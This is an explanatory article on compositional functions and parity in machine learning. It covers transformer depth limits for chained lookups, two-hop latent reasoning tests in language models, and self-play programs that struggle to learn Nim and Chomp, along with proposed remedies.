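Researchers use the word "compositional" in two senses. In the broad sense, a function is compositional if it consists of many small parts. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Position*. They call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it combines simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of these functions grows at most polynomially with d. For example, an image classifier might combine pixels into edges, edges into shapes and shapes into objects.

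Tomaso Poggio, one of the paper's four authors, has argued for years that this property explains why deep networks can handle inputs with thousands of dimensions. To approximate such a function of d inputs to within ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters. A deep network whose connections match the function's structure needs about d · ε^(−2). For ten inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10 billion parameters for the shallow network and 1,000 for the deep one.

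Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because the computation translates into a circuit of polynomially many gates that each read a few inputs. The property is therefore too common to explain which functions networks learn, and even hidden parities have it. Danhofer and colleagues accept that it explains what networks can represent better than what they can learn. They cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist.

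An earlier review, *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), gives parity as an example of a function that a deep network can represent with exponentially fewer units than a shallow one. This is true of circuits of AND and OR gates, but one hidden layer of N ReLU units can compute the parity of N bits. Parity is therefore hard for ordinary networks for some reason other than a need for depth.

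In the narrower sense, a compositional task is a chain whose steps have to happen in order, like the one about Ana. For training, it matters most whether the intermediate results correlate with the final answer. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduces the Random Hierarchy Model, a kind of artificial data in which each class label generates a group of high-level features, each of which generates lower-level features, and so on down to the input. Because the rules are random, low-level features usually correlate with the features above them, and a network can start learning from those correlations. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a variant whose rules spread the low-level features so evenly that no single low-level feature predicts the feature above it.

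Few rules leave no trace, meaning no correlation between any single low-level feature and the high-level feature. Suppose each level has three features, and each high-level feature can appear as any of three pairs of low-level ones. The nine pairs can be divided among the high-level features in 1,680 ways, and only 12 leave no trace. All 12 are addition modulo 3 with the features relabelled. With two features at each level and two pairs for each high-level feature, the only rules that leave no trace are XOR and its opposite, and a hierarchy of XORs computes parity.

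*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a gradient-based method can efficiently learn tree-shaped circuits when their parts correlate with the circuit's output. For two fair bits, the output of an AND gate correlates with each input, since it is 1 half of the time if the first bit is 1 and never if the first bit is 0. The XOR of the same bits correlates with neither input. The method can use a deep network to learn some trees of AND and OR gates that would need exponentially many units in a shallow network with bounded weights. These trees are easier to learn than parity, even though they need more depth.

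### One attention layer

A transformer needs enough layers to follow a chain, even if someone chooses its weights by hand. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied prompts that list everyone's mother, then every woman's profession, and end with a question about the profession of John's mother. They proved that a single attention layer cannot answer reliably once the lists are long enough.

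The proof involves three people. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace sends the name of John's mother, Helen. Faye knows the question is about John but not who his mother is, so her message has to cover every profession Xavier might need.

If there are n women and n professions, there are n^n possible lists, and Faye needs n log₂ n bits to tell Xavier which one she has. If she sends fewer bits, she must send the same message for at least two lists. These lists give different professions for at least one woman, and if that woman is John's mother, Xavier cannot know which one is right.

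An attention layer has the same limitation. At the position of the query, each attention head computes a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another. A token's contribution to these sums depends only on that token and the query. The profession tokens therefore contribute the same numbers whoever John's mother is, and these numbers play the part of Faye's message. If there are H heads, each of which outputs d numbers with p bits of precision, the message has H(d + 1)p bits. The layer must fail on some prompts whenever

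H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the message has 66,048 bits, so failures are certain once each list has more than about 5,300 entries. At 10,000 entries, the theorem guarantees errors on at least 17% of random prompts.

The proof barely uses the list of mothers. As Peng and colleagues point out, the same reasoning rules out even a single lookup by a one-layer model, such as finding Einstein's birthplace in a long list, if the answer has to appear at the last token and the name comes earlier. A second layer removes this obstacle because the first can copy the name to the last position. The bound therefore has little bearing on models with dozens of layers.

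### Several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to any fixed number of layers. They considered transformers in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. Their prompts list the tables in the reverse of the order in which the chain uses them, followed by the question. Positions in the first table therefore cannot receive results from later tables. Roughly speaking, the last position has to collect the intermediate results one at a time, using one layer for each.

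A small transformer with L + 1 layers can follow a chain of L lookups, but with L layers the model's size has to grow as a power of the prompt length. The proof needs no unproven assumption, but it relies on each position seeing only itself and earlier positions. A similar bound for transformers without that restriction would be a breakthrough in circuit theory. If every position can see the whole prompt, the number of layers only has to grow like log L, because the network can join neighbouring steps in pairs.

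The theorem applies only to enormous prompts. It requires H · d · p to be at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is now the number of tokens. With the same heads and precision as before, H · d · p is 2^16, so a two-layer model would need a prompt of at least 2^4096 tokens, or about 10^1233. The result shows that longer chains eventually need more layers or a much larger model, but it doesn't limit what a model can do with any prompt that a computer could process.

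Peng and colleagues also prove a conditional result for transformers with any fixed number of layers. One case is solving simultaneous equations in which 1 + 1 = 0, as one would to find a hidden parity. Such a transformer cannot solve large enough systems of these equations in one forward pass unless two classes of problems that need very little memory turn out to be the same.

### Learning a chain from examples

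Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied when a model can learn a chain of functions through training. In their example, the model has to work out what day John plays from a prompt containing two facts, that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. The model has to supply the fact that quarterbacks play football.

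In their mathematical version, k tables in the prompt alternate with k hidden tables, which the learner must infer from examples. Each table is a permutation, a one-to-one mapping from a set of N elements to itself. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers (five for k = 16) can represent the whole chain. The first layer combines each hidden table with the prompt table that follows it, at every point of the chain at once. The second joins neighbouring steps into double steps, the third joins those into steps of four, and so on. Assuming an unproven conjecture about parallel computing, Sanford and others showed that a closely related task needs a depth that grows like log k.

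Finding the hidden tables is much harder. With 16 tables of five elements, there are about 10^33 possible combinations. Ignoring constants, one or two hundred examples contain enough information to identify the right one. But Wang and colleagues proved that for a statistical-query learner, such as gradient descent with noisy gradients, either the number of queries or the precision must grow exponentially with k.

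The reason is much the same as for hidden parity. Suppose the learner knows every hidden table except one, which it guesses at random. Its final answer is then right once in N times on average, no better than chance. Unlike with parity, a nearly correct guess does help, because a table with only two entries swapped still gives mostly right answers. The proof avoids this problem by using a large collection of chains that agree with each other hardly more often than chance.

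Including shorter chains in the training data removes the difficulty. In one version, the transformer learns single steps first, then chains of two, four and eight, up to k. The number of examples in the theorem grows like k⁴N⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling k multiplies this number by 16, whereas it would square a number that grows exponentially, such as N^k. Wang and colleagues proved that training on a mixture of all these lengths also works. Until a layer has learned its step, it passes on a uniform average that gives the next layer almost no gradient, so the layers learn in the right order without a planned curriculum.

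The proofs cover a simplified transformer, in which some weights already match the solution and each attention layer needs only one large gradient step. In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, a standard transformer learned four-fold composition from 100,000 examples that mixed chains of one, two and four steps, but failed when trained only on four-step chains. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that ordinary text may provide a similar mixture, since people often write down intermediate results.

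The one-layer and multi-layer bounds for chains are unconditional. The statistical-query bound is also unconditional, but it covers only one type of learner. The other limits depend on unproven conjectures.

### Long multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on three tasks with many dependent steps: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and accuracy fell to almost zero on larger problems.

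They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed the intermediate calculations. Continuing for 420,000 training steps, at a cost of $50,000, did not help.

The models often got part of a wrong answer right, and Dziri and colleagues could predict which part. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit correlates strongly with their first digits. The models learned these relationships without learning the whole calculation. Correct answers also tended to involve partial calculations that had appeared in training.

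Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers may be inherently limited on tasks that chain functions together. Their experiments could not establish this, because a model that fails on larger problems after training on small ones may just have learned the wrong procedure.

### Joining two facts

A two-hop question is a smaller test, and its failures are easier to interpret because researchers can check that the model knows both facts. A correct answer may still come from memory, since the training data may contain the complete chain. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled this out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by using invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing".

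They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts like these. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The other 243 were for testing. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

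The result changed when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and when only the first fact was invented. For example, after Llama 3 8B learned the favourite programming languages of fictional people, it could sometimes name the creator of a person's favourite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly. It recalled the real-world fact about 65% of the time, so it completed a little under a third of the chains it could have. Balesni and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning stores "Hay" in a form suited to outputting the name, which the model cannot use to look up where Hay was born.

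Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found strong evidence for this explanation. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the fact that someone is now a citizen of Japan. The model repeats the fact correctly, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the old country's head of state or just outputs "Japan". Shi found that in the layers where the second lookup takes place, the model's internal representation of "that person's country" was no closer to Japan than before the fine-tuning. Replacing it with the original model's representation of Japan raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55% in Qwen2.5-7B.

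Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the two representations together. On 213 questions, this raised the same model's accuracy from 30% with ordinary fine-tuning to 71%. The original model scored 54% on the same chains with its original facts. Much of the failure with newly taught facts therefore came from the fine-tuning method. But Shi's experiments used bridges that the models already knew, so they don't fully explain the results for chains in which both facts are invented. The original models also failed on almost half of the chains made from facts they had learned in pretraining.

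### How many hops in one forward pass

Models learn this ability slowly from pretraining alone. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which a model has to follow one link in the prompt and then retrieve a birth year. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did noticeably better than the other models tested, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

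Larger models do better at chaining functions. Around the start of 2026, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately from memory.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
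| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All models were at or near chance on four hops. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler carries no information about the answer, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute, and it raised Gemini's three-hop accuracy from 18% to 34%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

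A model can combine facts more easily when it can recall them in parallel. Gemini 3 Pro could add two recalled numbers 89% of the time, but it could name the element whose atomic number was the sum only 36% of the time. Naming the element requires another lookup after the addition.

In *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), Detkov, Karish and colleagues directly compared models' use of facts in the prompt with their use of facts in memory. They built chains of up to six hops from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and switched off the models' reasoning. The memory test included only chains in which the model knew every fact. The prompt test used invented names for every person and thing and added 16 decoy chains.

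When the facts were in the prompt, the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly followed every two-hop chain and at least 94% of three-hop chains. Kimi did best on long chains, but its accuracy fell from 81% at four hops to 29% at six. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they got 37% to 64% of two-hop chains right and at most 12% of four-hop chains. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and memory, they got 36% to 71% of six-hop chains right.

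In a different, much harder test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The same three models almost always named a direct neighbour correctly, but they found a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Another 12 models, with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern. The task takes more than a single chain of lookups, because each point has about three neighbours on average and the model also has to rule out points it could reach in one step.

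The number of layers is unlikely to explain why models complete only two or three hops from memory. Even Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, has 28 layers, and L + 1 layers are enough for L lookups in a prompt. A more plausible cause is where a model stores its facts. Attention can look up a fact from the prompt in many layers, but a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it. If the second fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first, the forward pass has already passed that layer when it finds the bridge. Storage order cannot be the whole explanation, though. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama 3 8B to store first facts in its early layers and second facts in later ones, and it still could not combine invented facts without writing out the steps.

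## Nim and other impartial games

The winning strategy in Nim consists of a few parity calculations. A program that learns Nim by playing against itself is not given the correct answers, so it has to find the strategy from its own games. Because the best move in any position is easy to calculate, researchers can check exactly what the program has learned.

### The nim-sum

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves in any position. Chess is partisan, because only White can move the white pieces.

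Charles Bouton published the complete strategy in 1901. Write the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and find the parity of each column. These parities form a binary number called the nim-sum. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 it is 1011, which is 11 in ordinary notation:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
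| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A player who has to move when the nim-sum is zero loses against perfect play. If the nim-sum is anything else, the player can win by making it zero. In this position the two fives cancel, and 1 and 3 have a nim-sum of 2, so the player must take 7 counters from the heap of nine to leave 2. No other move wins, because the binary 8s column contains a single 1 and only a move in the heap of nine can remove it.

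The strategy works because every move changes exactly one heap. This changes the parity of at least one column, so a move from a nim-sum of zero always leaves a nonzero nim-sum. If the nim-sum is not zero, the player can make it zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns. The move is legal because the leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, which makes the heap smaller. A player who does this on every turn eventually takes the last counter.

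Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy showed in the 1930s that every position in an impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, provided the game must end and the last player to move wins. The size of that heap is the position's Grundy number. It is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is not the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move.

For example, suppose players may take only one or two counters at a time from a single heap. An empty heap has the Grundy number 0. A heap of one can only become empty, so its number is 1. A heap of two can reach heaps with the numbers 0 and 1, so its number is 2. A heap of three can reach heaps with the numbers 1 and 2, so its number is 0 and the player to move loses. The Grundy number of a game made of independent parts is the nim-sum of the parts' Grundy numbers.

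Zhou and Riis conclude that the difficulties of learning Nim extend to impartial games in general. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis notes more cautiously that not every impartial game contains a hard parity problem. In some games, finding the Grundy numbers of the parts is much harder than combining them.

A neural network can represent the strategy for Nim. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network that plays with three heaps of up to seven counters. Its designers set the weights directly to compute the nim-sum, and it wins from all 448 winning positions. As with parity, it is harder to determine whether training can find such weights.

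### Self-play and wrong labels

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. It combines a tree search with two networks, which usually share most of their layers. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

Before each move, the search runs a fixed number of simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly chooses the move with the highest value of

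Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, and P is the move's probability according to the policy network. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c controls how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. After all the simulations, the program usually plays the most visited move.

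If two moves seem equally good, the search visits a move to which the policy network assigns a probability of 97.4% about 490 times as often as one with 0.2%. This saves a great deal of work when the network is good, but a bad network can direct the search away from the best move.

After a batch of games, training adjusts the policy network to match the share of visits each move received. It adjusts the value network to match the game results, labelling each position a win if the player who faced it won the game and a loss otherwise.

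Early in training, both sides play badly and many of these labels are wrong. Suppose the first player faces 1, 3, 5, 5, 9 and takes 8 from the heap of nine, leaving 1, 3, 5, 5, 1. The second player could now win by taking the whole heap of three. If the second player misses this and eventually loses, a winning position gets labeled as a loss. In chess and Go, this problem is usually temporary, because even weak networks can learn something from noisy results. They then play better games, which produce more accurate labels.

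Parity is less forgiving. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested how many wrong labels a network can tolerate when learning it. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on a mixture of strings with few and many 1s, which makes parity easier to learn. To imitate self-play, they reduced the proportion of wrong labels as the network improved. If the proportion started at ρ₀ and the network's accuracy was x, at least one half, the proportion of wrong labels was

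ρ = 2ρ₀(1 − x)

With ρ₀ = 20%, for example, an accuracy of 75% would reduce the share of wrong labels to 10%. The LSTM learned parity on 20-bit strings with more than 95% accuracy even when 45% of the labels were wrong at the start, but on 100-bit strings it failed if more than 5% were wrong.

Zhou and Riis found that even with correct labels, more runs failed to learn within the limit of 7.5 million training steps as strings got longer, so wrong labels were not the only reason longer strings were harder. Their experiment shows that noise could stop a program from learning Nim, but it does not measure how much noise real self-play produces, because it left out the tree search and the changing mixture of positions.

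### Five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis tested real self-play in a 2026 study in *Machine Learning*. The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The next board added a heap of 11, and the largest also added a heap of 13. The program's network had a 128-unit LSTM layer that fed both the policy and the value outputs. The program ran 50, 60 or 100 simulations per move, depending on the board. The network's input contained a 1 for each remaining counter and a 0 for each missing one. To find the nim-sum, the network therefore had to convert the counters in each heap into binary digits and then find the parity of each digit across heaps.

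The table shows how often the value network correctly told winning positions from losing ones. The last column, derived from the game's rules, gives the score for calling every position a win.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network | Always predicting a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | near 50% | 93.6% |

Most Nim positions are winning. On the five-heap board only one in ten is losing, because whatever the first four heaps are, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the last heap makes the nim-sum zero. A network that always answered "winning" would therefore be right on 90% of positions. Zhou and Riis tested the five-heap network on every position, so its 90% accuracy is no evidence that it had learned anything about the nim-sum. They treat 50% as the score for guessing and read the figures as a steep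 decline from good performance. The seven-heap result is a clear failure, but the value figures do not show that the five-heap network was much better.

The policy network provides better evidence of a decline. On five heaps, its preferred move was a winning move about 40% of the time, well above the rate for random moves. On seven heaps, its choices were almost indistinguishable from random.

In the opening position, the five-heap program's policy gave 97.9% probability to the correct move, taking the whole heap of nine. But in the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, it gave 97.4% to taking 8 from the heap of nine, which loses. The value network correctly rated the resulting position as terrible, at −0.99. Even so, the search failed to identify the winning move, taking 7 from that heap, in more than four million simulations. Zhou and Riis's visit shares imply that the search tried this move only once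 in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in total.

The game has only 3,840 positions, so an exhaustive search would have solved it almost immediately. The low policy probability does not fully explain why this search failed. The search had already found a low value for taking 8, and it would have returned to taking 7 if the first visit to that move had produced a good value. The value network therefore presumably also gave a wrong value to the position after the winning move.

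Search sometimes corrected the policy. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10 counters, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 10. The policy's top four choices were all losing moves, and after 1,024 simulations the winning move had received only 0.29% of the visits. Its share rose to 53.7% after 65,536 simulations and 99.1% after four million.

On the opening position with seven heaps, the policy was almost uniform and the values were close to zero, so neither network gave the search useful guidance. After more than four million simulations, the search had not settled on any of the three winning moves. Taking 7 from the heap of eleven received 1.15% of the visits, and taking 11 from the heap of thirteen received 0.65%. The third winning move is to take 3 from the heap of nine, though the paper lists it as taking 7.

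### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion always gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, against any opponent, while an expert plays the best move in every legal position. A champion can have large gaps in its knowledge if it can always steer the game away from them.

One example starts with a heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The first player should take both counters from the heap of 2. Every later move takes one counter, and the choice of heap doesn't matter, so the first player is certain to win. A program can therefore become a champion at this game by memorising a single move. An expert also has to know what to do if some of the single counters are gone and the heap of 2 is still there. The right move is to take both counters from the heap of 2 if an even number of single counters remains, and only one of them if the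 number is odd, so an expert must be able to compute parity.

Zhou and Riis measured their programs' progress towards becoming champions with Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from game results. Each new version played against all its predecessors. The rating rose quickly on five heaps, rose more slowly on six, and levelled off after about 420 rounds of training on seven. These ratings show that the programs got better at beating their earlier versions, but a champion must beat any opponent. Games against a perfect Nim player, which takes only a few lines of code to write, would have been a more direct test.

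The distinction is still useful for judging trained programs, because success from the usual starting position is weak evidence of skill in rare positions. For the expert measure, Zhou and Riis used the accuracy of the two networks without the search. This can underestimate the complete program, as in the six-heap example, although the search did not help in the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9.

### Lookup tables and a partisan Nim

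To test whether the failures came from the networks or from other parts of self-play, such as poor exploration, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables and kept the other settings the same. A lookup table stores a separate policy and value for every position. It can therefore record any function, including the nim-sum, but updating the entry for one position doesn't change the entries for others.

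On five heaps, the policy table eventually reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network. The search had therefore produced enough good information to learn most of the winning moves, but the network failed to use it. This is the study's best evidence that something about the network caused the problem.

The value results do not support the same conclusion. The value table was also about 80% accurate and the network 90%, but 90% of the test answers were wins, so always predicting a win would have done at least as well as either. The test therefore cannot establish that values are easier to generalise than moves, which is how Zhou and Riis interpret the small difference between the table and the network.

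The second control was a partisan version of Nim on the same five heaps. The first player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the second only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with no counters left to take loses. Taking one counter at a time is always best because it leaves the player as many future turns as possible. Within ten rounds of training, the policy network gave high probability to taking one counter. In one position, such moves had a combined probability of 93% when the first player was to move and 83% when the second was.

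Zhou and Riis conclude that parity is the main obstacle in ordinary Nim. Their result on the partisan game shows that their program and its input format can work, but that game removes much more than parity. Neither player can take the other's counters, so the best move never depends on what the opponent has done or on how the heaps compare. Judging who is winning only requires comparing two totals, which is similar to a majority vote. A more convincing control would keep the interaction between heaps and replace the nim-sum with a rule that is less sensitive to single counters.

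The networks were also small and trained on few games. A random game on seven heaps lasts about 16 moves, so 500 rounds of 100 games would produce about 800,000 positions, many of them repeats. The seven-heap board has 645,120 possible positions. A network that relied on memory would therefore have seen too few of them, though one that had found the rule would not need to see them all. Zhou and Riis report that adding LSTM layers often made training unstable, and they leave other designs to future work. They say they aimed to diagnose the difficulty, not to prove that AlphaZero-style programs cannot master Nim.

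Delétang and colleagues trained an LSTM that computed parity perfectly on strings of up to 500 bits, so an inability of LSTMs to learn parity cannot explain the network's difficulty with Nim. In Nim, the network has to learn several parities at once, from counters that are not in binary, and with labels that depend on its own play. The experiments do not show how much each of these three factors contributes.

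### Adding the previous board

Riis asks what a network would need in addition to the current board. A 2026 revision of this work proves that its simplified fixed-grid networks cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size, because they cannot compute parity at every length. The proof considers positions with one heap of 2 counters and other heaps of 0 or 1. The only winning move leaves 1 counter in the heap of 2 if the number of counters in the other heaps is odd, and none if it is even, so a network that always finds this move has computed parity. Riis points out that the theorem does not cover the ordinary networks in the paper's experiments and cannot explain a failure on a board of one particular size, such as seven heaps.

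The proposed remedy is to show the network the previous board as well. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. The board's nim-sum is now 1, the nim-sum of the changed heap's old and new sizes. The player can return it to zero by reducing the 3 to 2. The network can therefore get the nim-sum by comparing the two boards, without combining all the heaps.

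Riis tested this on 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using a million examples with correct answers instead of self-play. In each example, the previous board had a nim-sum of zero and the opponent had then made a random move. Two networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units, received the heap sizes in binary. The one given only the current board chose a winning move about 8% of the time, compared with about 6.7% for guessing among the 15 possible nonzero nim-sums. The one given both the current and previous boards did so more than 99.9% of the time.

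Even with both boards, learning was gradual. After 23 passes through the data, the second network was right only 54% of the time. By then it could almost always find the top three binary digits of the nim-sum, and 46,204 of its 46,206 mistakes on the test examples were due to the last digit alone. Accuracy rose to 88% after 45 passes and 99% after 67.

These figures come from a single training run for each network. The comparison shows how much a well-chosen extra input can help, but the second network had an easier problem, which relies on the previous board having a nim-sum of zero, and it did not learn to compute the nim-sum of 20 heaps. Its method does not help a player find the first winning move or recover a winning position after an earlier mistake. The experiment also supplied correct answers, and Riis leaves open whether self-play could discover the same method.

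Another remedy uses only the current board but plays out several complete games from it. In the first game, both sides always take one counter. From the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, which has 23 counters, this game lasts 23 moves and the first player wins, so the last binary digit of the nim-sum is 1. In the next game, both sides take two counters from a heap whenever they can and otherwise take one. This game lasts 14 moves, so the first player loses. Riis proves that the result gives the parity of the last two digits together, so the second-last digit is also 1. Two more games, with steps of four and eight, give the remaining digits, and the nim-sum is 1011 in binary, or 11.

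Riis trained a network to imitate these four ways of playing on boards with 20 heaps. It combined the results of the games and correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as winning or losing, compared with 76.8% for the first game alone. Two of the four learned games gave the wrong result on about a quarter of the positions, but these errors never changed the final classification.

The third remedy is a recurrent network that reads the heaps one at a time and updates a running nim-sum. Riis proves that suitable weights exist but does not train such a network. Like the complete games, it works by splitting a long calculation into many small steps.

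### Chomp

Chomp is an impartial game with no known simple general strategy. Players start with a rectangular grid of squares. On each turn, a player chooses a square and removes it together with every square below it and to its right. The player who has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

On any board larger than one square, the first player can win. Suppose the first player takes only the bottom right square. If the opponent had a winning reply, the first player could have made that move at the start, because that move also removes the bottom right square. This proves that a winning first move exists without showing which one it is.

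On a square board, the winning first move is easy to find. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length. These act like two equal Nim heaps, and the first player can win by copying each of the opponent's moves in the other heap.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares the moves of AlphaZero-style programs trained on Chomp with those of an exact solver. The programs ran 800 simulations per move and trained on ten rounds of 700 games. In sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, they used the copying strategy and made no mistakes. On slightly rectangular boards, where copying doesn't work from the opening position, they usually made a mistake on their first move.

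They then tried two changes. One gave the network the three most recent boards instead of one. The other kept a single board but added a training term that rewarded the policy network for choosing the solver's best moves. They played 60 games for each version and board, using programs from three training runs. The table gives the share of winning positions in which each program chose a winning move, and the number of games without a mistake.

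| Training | 9 × 10, winning moves | 9 × 10, perfect games | 10 × 11, winning moves | 10 × 11, perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One board | 60.9% | 0 | 47.4% | 0 |
| Three boards | 48.3% | 0 | 46.3% | 0 |
| One board and solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 | 100% | 60 |

Earlier boards did not help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues explain that a move in Nim changes one heap, so comparing two boards shows a simple difference. A move in Chomp can remove squares from many rows at once, and no equally simple comparison gives the new Grundy number. Also, even in Nim the comparison works only if the previous board had a nim-sum of zero, and the Chomp programs typically lost their winning position on the first move. The Chomp result does not contradict the experiment on 20 heaps, but it suggests that adding earlier boards does not help in every impartial game.

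The same study suggests caution about blaming parity. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. It is a partisan game with no nim-sum, yet the ordinary program played none of its 60 games perfectly. It chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, and its first mistake came, on average, within its first few moves. Training on the solver's moves raised that rate to 84.9% but still produced no perfect games. A short run of self-play can therefore leave many mistakes even when the strategy does not depend on the nim-sum.

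Kong and colleagues also looked for wrong labels by counting positions that were lost according to the solver but that the player to move went on to win. With the ordinary program, this happened in 3.1% of lost positions on the 9 × 10 Chomp board, 4.3% on the 10 × 11 board and 14.4% in Connect Four. In the simulated parity task, more than 5% wrong labels prevented learning on strings of 100 bits, but the two measures are not directly comparable because the Chomp figures come from games played after training and leave out winning positions that the player went on to lose. This kind of error was more common in Connect Four, where the program chose good moves more often, so it alone is unlikely to explain the trouble with Chomp.

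The solver's labels affected performance on Chomp much more than any change to the input, but they did not always produce an expert. The program that played perfectly in all 60 games on the 10 × 11 board found a winning move in only 29 of 35 positions that Kong and colleagues reached by playing random moves.

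## What changes when the steps are written out

Two of Riis's remedies for Nim, the complete games and the recurrent network, replace one long calculation with many short ones. A language model can do the same for parity by writing down the running parity after each bit. For the string 10110100, this gives:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

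Each running parity is the XOR of the bit above it and the running parity to its left, with 0 used as the left value for the first bit. A model that answers at once has to compute a function of all eight bits, and flipping any one of them changes the answer. If the model writes out the second row, it applies XOR to two bits at a time, so each of the eight steps has only four possible inputs. The last result is the answer.

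In hidden parity, the learner also has to find which bits are relevant. If 32 of 64 bits are relevant, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible subsets. Training examples can also include labels for intermediate results, which is known as intermediate supervision. If these labels give the running parity after each relevant bit, the XOR of two neighbouring running parities always equals a single input bit, while any other input bit matches it only half the time. The learner can therefore find the relevant bits one at a time, with at most 64 candidates for each.

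### Labels for the parts

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compared training with and without intermediate labels. Each input was a set of k small images, each showing a straight line that sloped up or down. The answer was whether the number of downward-sloping lines was even or odd. One network gave each image a score, and a second network combined the scores.

Trained only on the final answers, the system succeeded with groups of one or two images but made no progress with groups of three, even after 20,000 training steps. When the training data also included the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough for every group size tested.

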